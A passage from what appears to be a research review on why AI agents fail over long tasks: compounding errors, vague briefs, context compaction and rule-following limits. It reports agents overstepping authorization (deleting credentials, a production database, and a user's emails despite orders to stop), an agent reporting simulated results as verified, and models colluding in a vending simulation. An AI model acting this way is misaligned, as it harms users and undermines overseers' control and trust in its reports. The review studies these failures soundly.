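In 68 of the 95 runs, or 72%, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in seven of the 68. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but continued without acting on it. One agent whose job was to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

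Detecting a problem wasn't enough to fix it either. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and the system responded in some way in 34, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the system made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false assumption, so it repeated the same loop in a slightly different form.

Claude did all of the annotation behind these numbers, and there is no measure of how well its annotations agree with people's on the same records. Claude also read each run in full, so evidence that looks obvious in its records may have been one line among thousands when the agent saw it. All the runs took place in sandboxes, and in 92 of the 95 no action touched a shared or outside system, so they show how false beliefs spread but very little about the damage those beliefs cause.

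The sample also contains only failed runs. It excludes any run in which an agent read the contradicting evidence, changed course and succeeded, so the figure of seven out of 68 does not show how often agents use evidence in general.

Zhao, Li and colleagues studied successful runs as well as failed ones. Signs of an error appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, at 74% and 72%, but agents responded to at least one of them in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. Part of that gap comes from counting responses in failed runs only before the point of no return, which often arrives within a step of the error, while successful runs have no cutoff. Still, the similar rates of warning signs suggest that a lack of warning signs is not the main reason runs fail.

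### How much one error causes the next

As the previous section noted, coding agents get 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates are 5.3% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues interpret these jumps as errors spreading through the run. However, the rates pool many tasks and models, and pooling can produce the same pattern even when errors don't spread.

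Suppose that errors within each run are independent, and that 92% of all steps belong to easy runs, where 1% of steps are wrong, and 8% belong to hard runs, where half are wrong. Most wrong steps then come from hard runs, so after a wrong step, the run is probably hard and the next step may well be wrong too. The error rate is 3.1% after a correct step and 41% after a wrong one, which nearly matches the coding data.

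Both explanations are probably partly right, and the share of runs with no errors gives some idea of the balance. If every coding run followed the same two rates, about 42% of 28-step runs would contain no wrong step, but 54% of the coding runs contained none. For computer use, the same calculation predicts 17% for a 31-step run, but the actual share was 55%. Allowing for differences in run length would raise the predicted shares, but probably not enough to explain the gap in computer use. Some runs must therefore be much more error-prone than others, which accounts for part of the jump, at least in computer use.

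Labeling may account for a little more, because when an agent takes several steps to carry out one bad decision, the annotators can mark each step as wrong.

Task difficulty has misled researchers on the related question of run length. Zhao, Li and colleagues cite a study of 9,374 trajectories by Mehtiyev and Assunção, in which longer runs were associated with failure, as is commonly found, but with success once the study controlled for difficulty. Comparing repeated runs of the same task by the same agent would remove much of the problem here too.

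Rahman and colleagues found more direct evidence that errors spread. They had an AI judge sort 6,967 mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. A developer who fixes the most frequent errors in the logs may be fixing consequences rather than causes. Two AI judges agreed only moderately on which mistakes were new (a kappa of 0.64), so the trend is more reliable than the exact shares.

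An experiment is better than either because it can change the errors while holding the task fixed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even Qwen3 32B, the best open-weight model in the first experiment, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

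The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen fraction of the model's past answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. With an error-free record, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which must be an effect of length. It fell further as the record contained more errors, so the models made more mistakes because they could see their own earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It plausibly occurs because models learn in training to continue a text the way it has been going, and a text full of mistakes usually continues with more of them.

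Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but earlier mistakes did not affect thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. So agents built on thinking models are probably less prone to it. But the experiment tested 2025 models on adding numbers, and it doesn't show how this year's models behave in long agent runs.

Even a model that is immune to self-conditioning can build on an earlier mistake. In the website run, continuing to write correct pages in the wrong directory was enough to make the run fail, whether or not the agent imitated its earlier error.

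### Errors that stay in the work itself

Documents are a good place to study this second route, because a damaged file can pass on an error even when the model remembers nothing. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on sequences of 20 edits to real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and crystallography. Each edit was a fresh session in which the model saw the current files and the new instruction but nothing from earlier sessions, so errors could carry over only through the files.

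The researchers paired each instruction with its reverse so that they didn't need a correct answer for every edit. In one pair, the model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original. After each pair, a program written for the document's field compared the result with the original and scored their similarity from 0 to 100. It ignored harmless changes, such as writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg, and penalised harmful ones, such as changing the amount to 800 g.

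After 20 edits, the three leading models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) lost an average of 25 points, and all 19 models together averaged a loss of about 50. The last column below shows what the score would have been if every pair of edits had removed the same proportion of the score as the first pair.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | After 20 at the initial rate of loss |
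|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39.4 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41.1 |

Laban and colleagues describe the errors as compounding. The errors do accumulate, since nothing repairs them, but all five models finished above the values in the last column. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 3.2 points in the first pair of edits and nothing measurable in the last. If damage to a document made the next edit more likely to go wrong, I would expect the losses to grow, and these scores show no sign of that. The slowdown also has mundane explanations: a model can't lose the same entry twice, fragile documents lose most of their content early, and later edits often repeat earlier ones.

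A short trial would have predicted these results poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had level scores after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20. The kind of document mattered at least as much as the model. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models kept a score of at least 98, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, did so in only 11 of the 52 fields.

Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and the models scored six points lower on average than they did without the tools. GPT-5.4 scored three points lower. The harness was basic, and the models still mostly rewrote whole files instead of using code to make small changes. They might do much better with a better harness. The test also left out the person who, in most offices, opens the file now and then and notices that an entry is missing.

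### Whether longer tasks fail in different ways

If errors accumulate, long tasks might fail for different reasons than short ones. Wang, Bai and colleagues used a benchmark called HORIZON to test this. They lengthened tasks in four settings (websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot) by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks into one, and collected more than 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. Success fell sharply once tasks passed a certain length. The drop came after very few additions on websites, and later on operating systems and databases.

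An AI judge then sorted the failures into seven types: trouble with the environment, misunderstood instructions, false assumptions, planning errors, forgotten constraints, a build-up of earlier errors, and lost memory. The judge agreed with one human annotator on 40 trajectories (a kappa of 0.84) more closely than two human annotators agreed with each other (0.61).

Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. But their main breakdown of failure types is by setting, so it shows that these failures are common without showing whether their share grows with task length. When defining the categories, they also described forgotten constraints, accumulated errors and lost memory as mainly long-task problems, so a high count of those types in long tasks would mean little without a comparison with short ones.

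The step-by-step labels from Rahman and colleagues suggest a smaller change in the mix of errors over a run. Action and reasoning errors were the most common in every third of a run. Errors with tools and setup fell from 14% of mistakes in the first third to about 3% in the last, while errors in checking the work or declaring it finished appeared mostly at the end. Memory errors were rare throughout, at 1.2% of all mistakes.

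This doesn't refute the HORIZON claim, because errors late in a run are not the same as errors in a long task, and the two groups define memory errors differently. If an agent forgets a constraint and then deletes a protected file, one group may call it a memory failure and the other a faulty action. Publishing the HORIZON failure types separately for each task length would be a much better test, and the trajectories for it already exist.

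## How the wording of instructions changes what an agent does

An agent can be set up to fail before its first step if the request leaves out something important. As described in the first section, a task specification has four parts: a goal, conditions that must stay true throughout, a set of authorized actions, and a budget. A typical one-line request gives only a rough statement of the goal.

### A complete brief

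Suppose a manager asks an agent to "archive the old customer records". "Old" could mean customers who have stopped buying, records created before a certain year, or outdated duplicates of current records. "Archive" could mean marking a record as inactive, copying it to cheaper storage, or copying it and then deleting the original. "Customer records" could mean the contact list alone or the invoices too, and the agent could work in the live database or a test copy. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 readings. In twelve of them the agent deletes records, and in six of those it deletes them from the live database.

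A complete brief could look like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Goal | Every customer in the live sales database whose last order was before 1 January 2023 has a copy in the archive table and the status "archived". |
| Conditions that must stay true | The customer table keeps the same number of rows. No invoice changes. |
| Authorized actions | Read the customer and order tables, add rows to the archive table, and change a customer's status. Ask before doing anything else. |
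| Budget | Two hours and 50,000 customers. If more than 50,000 match, stop and report the number. |

The brief needs both the conditions and the authorized actions, even though they overlap. An agent can break a condition using only authorized actions, for example if the database automatically deletes a customer's invoices when the status changes. The limit of 50,000 customers protects against mistakes in the brief itself, such as a mistyped year that matches nearly everyone.

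Even this brief leaves it unclear whether a customer who signed up but never ordered counts as old. The agent will probably discover this while writing the query, and then it has to guess or ask.

### Guessing instead of asking

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle gaps in their instructions. They wrote 69 routine software maintenance tasks, such as deleting an outdated branch of code, and worded each one 32 ways. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action (four levels), how precisely they identified the object (four levels), and whether they placed the work on a contained development system or a shared production system. Within each task, the files, tools and correct action stayed the same. A program compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the wrong object or gone further than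 the task required.

The agents could act without anyone's approval. These results pool five combinations of model and harness:

| What the wording varied | Runs in which the agent acted | Share of those runs with only the correct action |
|---|---|---|
| Action, from clearest to vaguest | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% |
| Object, from clearest to vaguest | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% |
| Setting, from contained to production | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% |

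Vague descriptions of the object led to by far the most damage, partly because of how the test was designed. If four objects fit "the old one", an agent that picks at random will be wrong 75% of the time. With the vaguest wording, agents changed a wrong object in 75.1% of the runs in which they acted. The share of these requests on which they acted at all, 59.5%, is therefore more informative. Agents also acted almost as often when the request specified a shared production system (last row), which is worrying.

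Across all 32 wordings, agents crossed a boundary in 27% to 46% of runs, depending on the model and harness. Among runs in which they acted, the range was 56% to 68%, though the paper's abstract gives this range as a share of all runs. Ordinary requests probably go wrong less often, since most of the wordings were deliberately vague. The published results also contain an error, because the shares of correct runs, runs that crossed a boundary and runs that did neither add up to between 115% and 121% instead of 100%. Correcting it probably wouldn't eliminate the effect of a vague object.

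### Stating what the agent may do

Users can also say what to work on without saying which actions they authorize. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call an action overeager if it goes beyond what the user authorized while the agent is doing an ordinary task. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an agent to tidy up a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and a file with the only copy of some production credentials. Three of the four agent products they tried deleted the credentials.

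In one experiment, researchers ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code, once with a paragraph stating what the user consented to and once without it. The requests were otherwise identical. Removing the paragraph raised the number of overeager runs from 0 to 13 with GLM-4.6, from 3 to 16 with MiniMax-M2.7, and from 3 to 12 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The size of this effect is quite uncertain. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand. In a larger set that also varied the style of the request, the files in the folder and other features, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. When they reran the small test on MiniMax-M2.7 with a different random seed, the rate without the paragraph was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. Their automatic scoring also flagged some harmless runs, and a person who rechecked 50 runs agreed with only 76% of its positive verdicts.

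Changing the harness made a bigger difference than changing the wording. In the larger set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, a harness that asks before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks (75% compared with 70%), although its figures exclude runs that timed out.

*SNARE* (2026) found overeager behavior in 19.5% of benign tasks over 10,000 runs, but it adapted its scenarios to provoke that behavior, so the rate doesn't estimate how often it occurs in everyday work. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses a design that could give a better estimate. It replays the first part of a coding session, lets the agent continue, and has an AI judge score only the continuation. The judge gives one score for how far the actions exceeded the user's authorization and another for how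 serious and reversible their effects were, with no credit for carrying out an unauthorized action competently.

### When agents ask

How often agents ask the user questions depends heavily on the model, and also on the harness. In tests by Ji and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38% of runs in the OpenCode harness and 45% in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-V4 asked in fewer than 2%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's own harness but 11% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing what it would do. Ji and colleagues suspect that agents ask more when the harness gives them a dedicated tool for it, but they didn't test this.

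Agents asked for clarification more often as the object of the request became vaguer. But when the action became vaguer, Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked in 63% of runs at the third level of vagueness and only 50% at the fourth. It's much easier to ask which of three branches to delete than to think of a useful question about a request that is vague throughout.

*LHAW* (2026) extends this kind of test to long tasks. It removes details about the goal, constraints, inputs or context from complete tasks and tests whether agents notice what is missing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that models differed widely in how they sought clarification on LHAW's 285 variants. It also notes that earlier benchmarks for long tasks didn't vary when the clarification came.

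Answering an agent's questions early can save hours of wasted work, but some gaps in the instructions only appear later. The question of how to handle customers without orders may not come up until the agent writes its query, perhaps at night when nobody is available to answer. The brief can include a fallback for such cases, such as "if you aren't sure about a customer, leave the record unchanged and list it in your report". The agent can then finish the clear cases without guessing about the rest.

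Asking also takes up a person's time. Suppose a person needs five minutes to answer a question. Asking is never worth it if a wrong guess would take two minutes to fix, but if the fix would take 40 hours, asking is worth it whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above about 0.2%. An agent should therefore ask much more often when its work touches a production system, where a wrong guess can take much longer to fix. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked only slightly more often, in 47% of runs on production systems compared with 42% on contained systems.

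People may also stop reading an agent's requests if it asks too often. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Many of those approvals are surely correct, but somebody who has clicked "yes" 50 times in a row is unlikely to read the next prompt closely.

### Rules that conflict

An agent usually gets instructions from more than one source. The company that deploys it writes general instructions, the user adds a request, and the project may contain a file of standing rules. Suppose the company forbids sending customer data outside the company, and a user asks the agent to send the archive to a supplier.

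OpenAI trains its models to settle such conflicts by rank. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains this ranking, called the chain of command, which is part of OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. OpenAI's own hard rules, at the "root" and "system" levels, come first, and neither developers nor users can override them. Developers' instructions come next, then users' instructions, and then guidelines, such as a default tone, which apply unless the context calls for something else. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher-ranking one. In the example, the company is the developer, so the agent should decline to send the archive.

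A project file has no level of its own in this ranking, so its authority presumably depends on where the harness inserts its text. If the file includes a rule to delete records after archiving them, and the user tells the agent to keep them, both may count as the user's instructions. In that case the ranking doesn't resolve the conflict, but the person writing the brief can prevent this by stating in advance which rule applies.

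Under the chain of command, OpenAI also expects an agent to fill gaps in a request on its own while limiting side effects. The agent should prefer actions that are reversible and in proportion to the task, but it has to balance these preferences against finishing quickly and effectively. An agent could follow this guidance reasonably well and still delete something the user wanted to keep, so a user who wants a firm ban on deletion should write one.

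OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't fully follow the specification. Training can lag behind the latest version, accidentally teach the wrong behavior, or fail to cover unusual situations. A model can also behave correctly in training for the wrong reasons and then act differently in a new setting.

Users' instructions can also conflict with built-in instructions that users don't see. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) examined the built-in instructions in 1,886 releases of five coding agents and found that developers often changed them without documenting why. A brief that worked last month may conflict with a rule added in an update. The study didn't measure how much these changes affect behavior, and it recommends experiments that vary only the built-in instructions.

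### Too many rules

A model can follow only so many rules at once, which limits how far adding rules can prevent conflicts and gaps. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model writes a business report that has to include up to 500 given words. When given 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68% of them.

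Newer models do far better on this test. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a May 2026 rerun by Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI systems. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the 5,000 words it was told to include, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Arize concludes that a prompt with 2,000 instructions will now probably work. But including a word is about the simplest instruction possible, and Arize concedes that the test doesn't prove models follow other kinds equally well.

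Results look much worse with mixed rules and a stricter score. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay, covering length, number of paragraphs, opening word, closing sentence, and required and forbidden words. An essay passed only if it met every rule. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 94% of the time with 10 rules, 24% with 40 and never with 80. No model passed more than 2% of the time with 80 rules.

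Part of the gap between the two tests arises because more rules give a model more chances to miss one, just as more steps give it more chances to make a mistake. If a model follows each rule 99% of the time and its lapses are independent, it follows all of 80 rules only 45% of the time. At 99%, GPT-5.5 still leaves out around 50 of 5,000 required words. That would hardly matter in a business report, but missing one rule about a live database could be serious.

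Arithmetic explains only part of the decline. Based on its result with 10 rules, Sonnet 5 should have passed 77% of the time with 40 rules, more than three times its actual rate. The rules may have interfered with each other, since every extra required word makes it harder to stay within the length limit. Eliav found the same decline when he scored only the five rules present in every version, which fits this explanation. If it's right, a model's ability to follow all its rules depends more on how they interact than on how many there are. Formatting the rules with headings and bullets gave no consistent benefit over plain text. Moving them from the general instructions to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to Sonnet 5.

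Rules for real agents are often conditional, such as "if a payment fails twice, notify the customer", which makes them harder to follow. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a test called AgentIF that used instructions from actual agent applications. The best model followed all the rules in fewer than 30% of cases. Results also depend heavily on the scoring method. In another study in the review, which gave models ten instructions at once, an AI judge scored 66% of the answers as following all ten, but a program scored only 21% that way.

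### Project instruction files

Many developers keep standing rules for coding agents in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of a run. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents generally followed these files and so tested and explored the code more thoroughly, but didn't solve significantly more tasks. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a larger study of Claude agents with the same result, but notes that failing to find an effect doesn't prove there isn't one.

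These studies measured whether the agent solved the task, which is the wrong measure for many of the rules that matter here. A rule such as "never run tests against the live database" could prevent a disaster without helping the agent fix bugs. Testing the rule would require tasks where the agent might otherwise run tests against the live database.

Average compliance can also be misleading. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found that compliance with individual instructions was strongly bimodal, with most instructions clustered at either high or low compliance. In an extreme case, an average of 70% would mean that agents always follow seven rules out of ten and never follow the other three. A team could find those three by testing each rule separately, then rewrite them or enforce them some other way. Testing won't work for rules that are too vague for anyone to verify whether the agent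 followed them.

The extra testing and exploration that long instruction files prompt take time and money, and they add steps in which something can go wrong. Rules that prescribe a method can also become outdated. If a file requires a backup command that the company has since replaced, the agent has to break the rule or fail the task. It's usually better for a brief to be strict about the object and the boundaries and leave the method open.

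### How much harm a better brief can prevent

An agent can break even a clear prohibition, as Replit's assistant did when it deleted a production database. One plausible reason is that training rewards agents for finishing tasks, which Ji and colleagues think encourages them to act when they should hold back. If so, agents would be more likely to break a ban when it keeps them from finishing a task.

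The evidence on this is mixed. Even with the consent paragraph in the request, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 each took an overeager action in 3 of 76 scenarios. But Kutomanov describes a 2026 study by Mittal that gave models formatting rules along with increasingly difficult tasks. The models followed the rules 2–21% less often, but compliance with prohibitions hardly fell. This isn't a strong test, because breaking a formatting rule rarely helps a model finish its task. A better test would give agents the same ban and the same task twice, once with a permitted way to finish and once without.

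There is a decent case that better instructions would prevent most of the harm. In the small paired test, adding one paragraph to the instructions eliminated at least three quarters of the overeager runs with every model. Among the runs where the agent acted in Ji and colleagues' tests, naming the object exactly raised the share of correct runs from 9% to 68%.

A good brief doesn't prevent every failure. In the same experiments, agents still crossed a boundary in about a third of the runs in which they acted on an exactly named object, although many of those requests were vague in other ways. Qu and colleagues warn that when a request spells out the boundaries, an agent may check its actions against the list instead of working out what the user would want. Anything missing from the list is then unprotected. Many failures also start after the agent has been briefed. Wang, Wen and colleagues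 traced only 13 of the 95 faults in their study to the stage where the agents set up the task, and ten of those concerned coordination between agents. Most of these runs were attempts at benchmark questions, which are usually more carefully worded than everyday requests, so the share of faults from that stage is probably higher in ordinary use.

Better briefs are worth writing because they take little effort, and the evidence is strongest for naming the exact object. But written rules only make rare, serious harm less likely. If an agent takes an overeager action in 3 of every 76 risky tasks, it has about a 55% chance of doing so at least once in 20 such tasks, assuming the runs are independent. A company that must not lose its customer table should therefore write "do not delete" in the brief and also give the agent a database login that can't delete anything.

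## How agents lose track of instructions and facts during a long run

An instruction in the brief, such as "do not delete", helps only while the agent can still read it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, to look through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces her post and describes her screenshot, which shows the agent working through commands to trash old mail while Yue told it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm. She had to run to the computer to stop it.

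Yue blamed compaction. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to make the harness summarize the run, and she says the summary left out her instruction. Her posts are good evidence that the deletions happened, though accounts of the damage vary. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds of deleted emails, while a researcher quoted in Ahmed's *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026) said the agent deleted the whole inbox. The evidence that compaction was the cause is weaker, because none of these accounts reproduces the summary, and Yue also said she might have missed a "be proactive" instruction when she removed them from the agent's standing files.

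### From step 1 to step 500

Suppose a harness has a context window of 200,000 tokens and compacts the record by having the model summarize it when the window is 90% full. The general instructions and tool descriptions take up 6,000 tokens, and each step adds 1,500. At step 1, the user writes "confirm before deleting". The model reads those exact words at every step until step 116, when the window reaches 90% and the first compaction happens. If each summary takes up 4,000 tokens, the next compactions come after steps 230, 344 and 458. At step 500, the model is working from the fourth summary, and it wrote each summary after the first from the one before.

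The first summary of an inbox job might say: "Goal: clean up the inbox. Reviewed 340 emails and found 212 promotional and spam emails to delete. Next: continue with the rest." Each part is close to the truth, but the job has changed from suggesting deletions to making them. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nobody can detect a summary's errors from the summary alone, so the agent can't notice the change by rereading its input. If the agent then writes "delete promotional mail" in a notes file, the altered goal will outlast later compactions too.

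The model may also become less likely to follow the rule before step 116, while the rule is still in the window. Models tend to use their input less well as it grows, and *Slipstream* (2026) reports that this is why many harnesses compact well before the window is full. In the adding experiment by Sinha and colleagues, accuracy fell over 100 turns even when the record contained no errors. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that models also produce short and inconsistent summaries when they have to compress 96,000 tokens at once.

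Input length affects some models more than others. In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), a product test by its makers, a very small model answered questions about recorded agent sessions better from a compacted version than from the full history. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models on long coding and research tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same whether the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, scored 0.38 on one benchmark when it compacted at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 or more. Compacting later means fewer summaries but longer inputs, so the first two models' scores could also have stayed flat because these two effects cancelled out.

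### How often rules survive a summary

A good task score doesn't show that an agent still has the user's rules in its context. In one of the benchmarks that Salle and colleagues used, agents had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that they could run but not read. The task had three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no code derived from the original. Although the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to keep the user's constraints, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

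On these figures, the first compaction loses about 31% of the rules, while each of the next nine loses only about 7% of those that remain. A rule in the 500-step example would have roughly a 56% chance of surviving all four summaries. Losses differ widely between models, with Opus 4.6 leaving out 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. Some of the later losses may also come from a change in the mix of models, because the two GPT models, which dropped the most rules, probably account for most of the runs with many compactions.

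Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had stated 269 requirements before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. Summaries lost 6% of requirements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. One plausible reason is that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. It needs a description of a website's content to keep building the site, but it can continue without the rule that one folder is off limits. The agent can also recover requirements about what to build from its own files, while the rule about the folder may exist only in the conversation.

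*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a far lower survival rate, averaging 17%. The researchers inserted 15 rules, one at a time, near the start of histories of about 100,000 tokens, then had several models and simpler programs compress them. The chat histories each joined about 128 separate conversations, so a summarizer could reasonably treat a rule from the first one as out of date. But survival still averaged only 5.4% in the research histories, which were single unbroken runs. Most of the summarizers were small open-weight models, which may explain more of the gap between 17% and 81%. GPT-5.4-mini kept from 6.7% to 98% of the rules, depending on the setting.

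Many more rules survived compaction when the history was shorter. At 10,000 tokens, up to about 90% survived in runs with tool use. Compacting earlier might therefore protect a rule better at each compaction, but it also means more compactions, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues didn't test which effect is larger over a whole run.

### Forgotten rules and outweighed rules

When an agent breaks a rule late in a run, the rule may be missing from its input, or it may be present but outweighed by a newer goal. These problems need different fixes, and the exact text the model received before the action shows which one occurred. Asking the agent afterwards doesn't work. OpenClaw admitted to Yue that it had violated her instructions, but she had already raised them again by then, so its answer doesn't show whether they were in its input during the deletions.

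Wang, Zhang and colleagues recreated her case with a different model and a simulated inbox. In each of 100 sessions, the user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act yet. No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterward, a scripted message told the agent to continue but didn't approve any deletions, and agents deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the instruction not to act yet in 75 sessions, and agents deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). They also deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary included it.

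Forgetting therefore caused most of the harm, but not all of it. When the user repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, agents still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, even though they could read the rule. Most likely, the summary had already made deletion the goal, and the model gave that goal more weight than the reminder. An earlier compaction also can't have removed Yue's three orders to stop. The model may have ignored them, or the harness may have held them until the agent finished what it was doing.

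In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models rules such as "never email anyone outside the company", and later sent them a request that broke the rule. No model complied with the request while the original rule was still in its context. After one compaction, the models complied in 30% of runs. An AI judge checked whether the rule survived in the summaries from five of the models, including some from runs in which an attacker tried to get the rule removed. Agents broke the rule in 38% of the runs where the summary omitted it and in none where the summary kept it.

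The rule may have held so well in Chen's test because the histories were short and the forbidden request arrived as a single, explicit question. In the inbox experiment, the agent was partway through a job that the summary had redefined. Chen also suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, because two models broke rules more often after compaction than when they had never received them. That claim rests on 27 runs per model in each condition. Across all seven models together, violations were less common after compaction (30% of runs) than with no rule (47%).

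How often an agent broke the rules depended heavily on which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke them in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A developer who tests only how well the acting model obeys rules will miss this. Compaction also raised violations of company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety rules by only six. Models often refuse to disclose someone's social security number whether or not a rule forbids it, but they can't know a company's spending limit unless the harness keeps it in the context.

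An agent can also drift from its goal even when its input still contains every instruction. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) measures this in a simulated stock-trading task. The agent has a main goal that favors one group of stocks, then meets a competing goal that favors another. It drifts through action if it buys stocks that serve the wrong goal, and through inaction if it keeps stocks it bought for a temporary goal after that goal has ended. Drift through inaction is harder to spot in a log because the agent does nothing. For example, an email agent told to skip careful checks during one urgent job might never resume them.

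Agents can lose track of their progress much as they lose track of rules. An agent working from a summary may continue from the wrong place in the task. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) stops runs at fixed points and samples 24 possible next actions for each of several versions of the history, including the full record and the summary. The experiments don't fully separate cases where the agent lacks information from cases where it has the information but uses it badly.

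### Running a simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether agents could keep doing a simple job well over a long time. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine that costs $2 a day. It has to find suppliers, order by email, restock and set prices for up to 2,000 messages. The model is given only the last 30,000 tokens of the record, but it can store notes in a scratchpad and two databases.

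Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, compared with $844 for one person who tried the task for five hours. Its worst run ended at $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. In its shortest run, it treated orders as delivered before they had arrived, so its attempts to restock failed. It also misread the rules, taking the business to fail after ten days without sales rather than ten days of unpaid fees. It emailed an imaginary executive team, declared the business closed and, when the daily fee was still charged, tried to contact the FBI.

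Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up, and concluded that memory limits weren't the cause. That doesn't quite follow, because a 30,000-token window is probably full for most of such a long run. Knowing when it first filled therefore doesn't help much in judging whether the agent later lost a particular fact. They also list forgotten orders among the typical failures. Still, the run that ended with the agent contacting the FBI looks more like a misreading than a memory failure. Better notes wouldn't have fixed it, and Sonnet never read the long daily notes it wrote in its scratchpad.

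The successor, *Vending-Bench 2*, covers a full simulated year. According to Epoch AI, it adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests, and scores agents on the money they have at the end. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test from this summer in which three models ran competing machines. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average balance of $11,182. The 2025 figures aren't comparable, because those agents had no competitors, ran for different lengths of time and got credit for unsold stock. Agents today stay in business much longer than in the worst runs of 2025, but we can't tell from a bank balance whether they forget less or just make better decisions with what they remember.

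### Scratchpad notes and breakdowns

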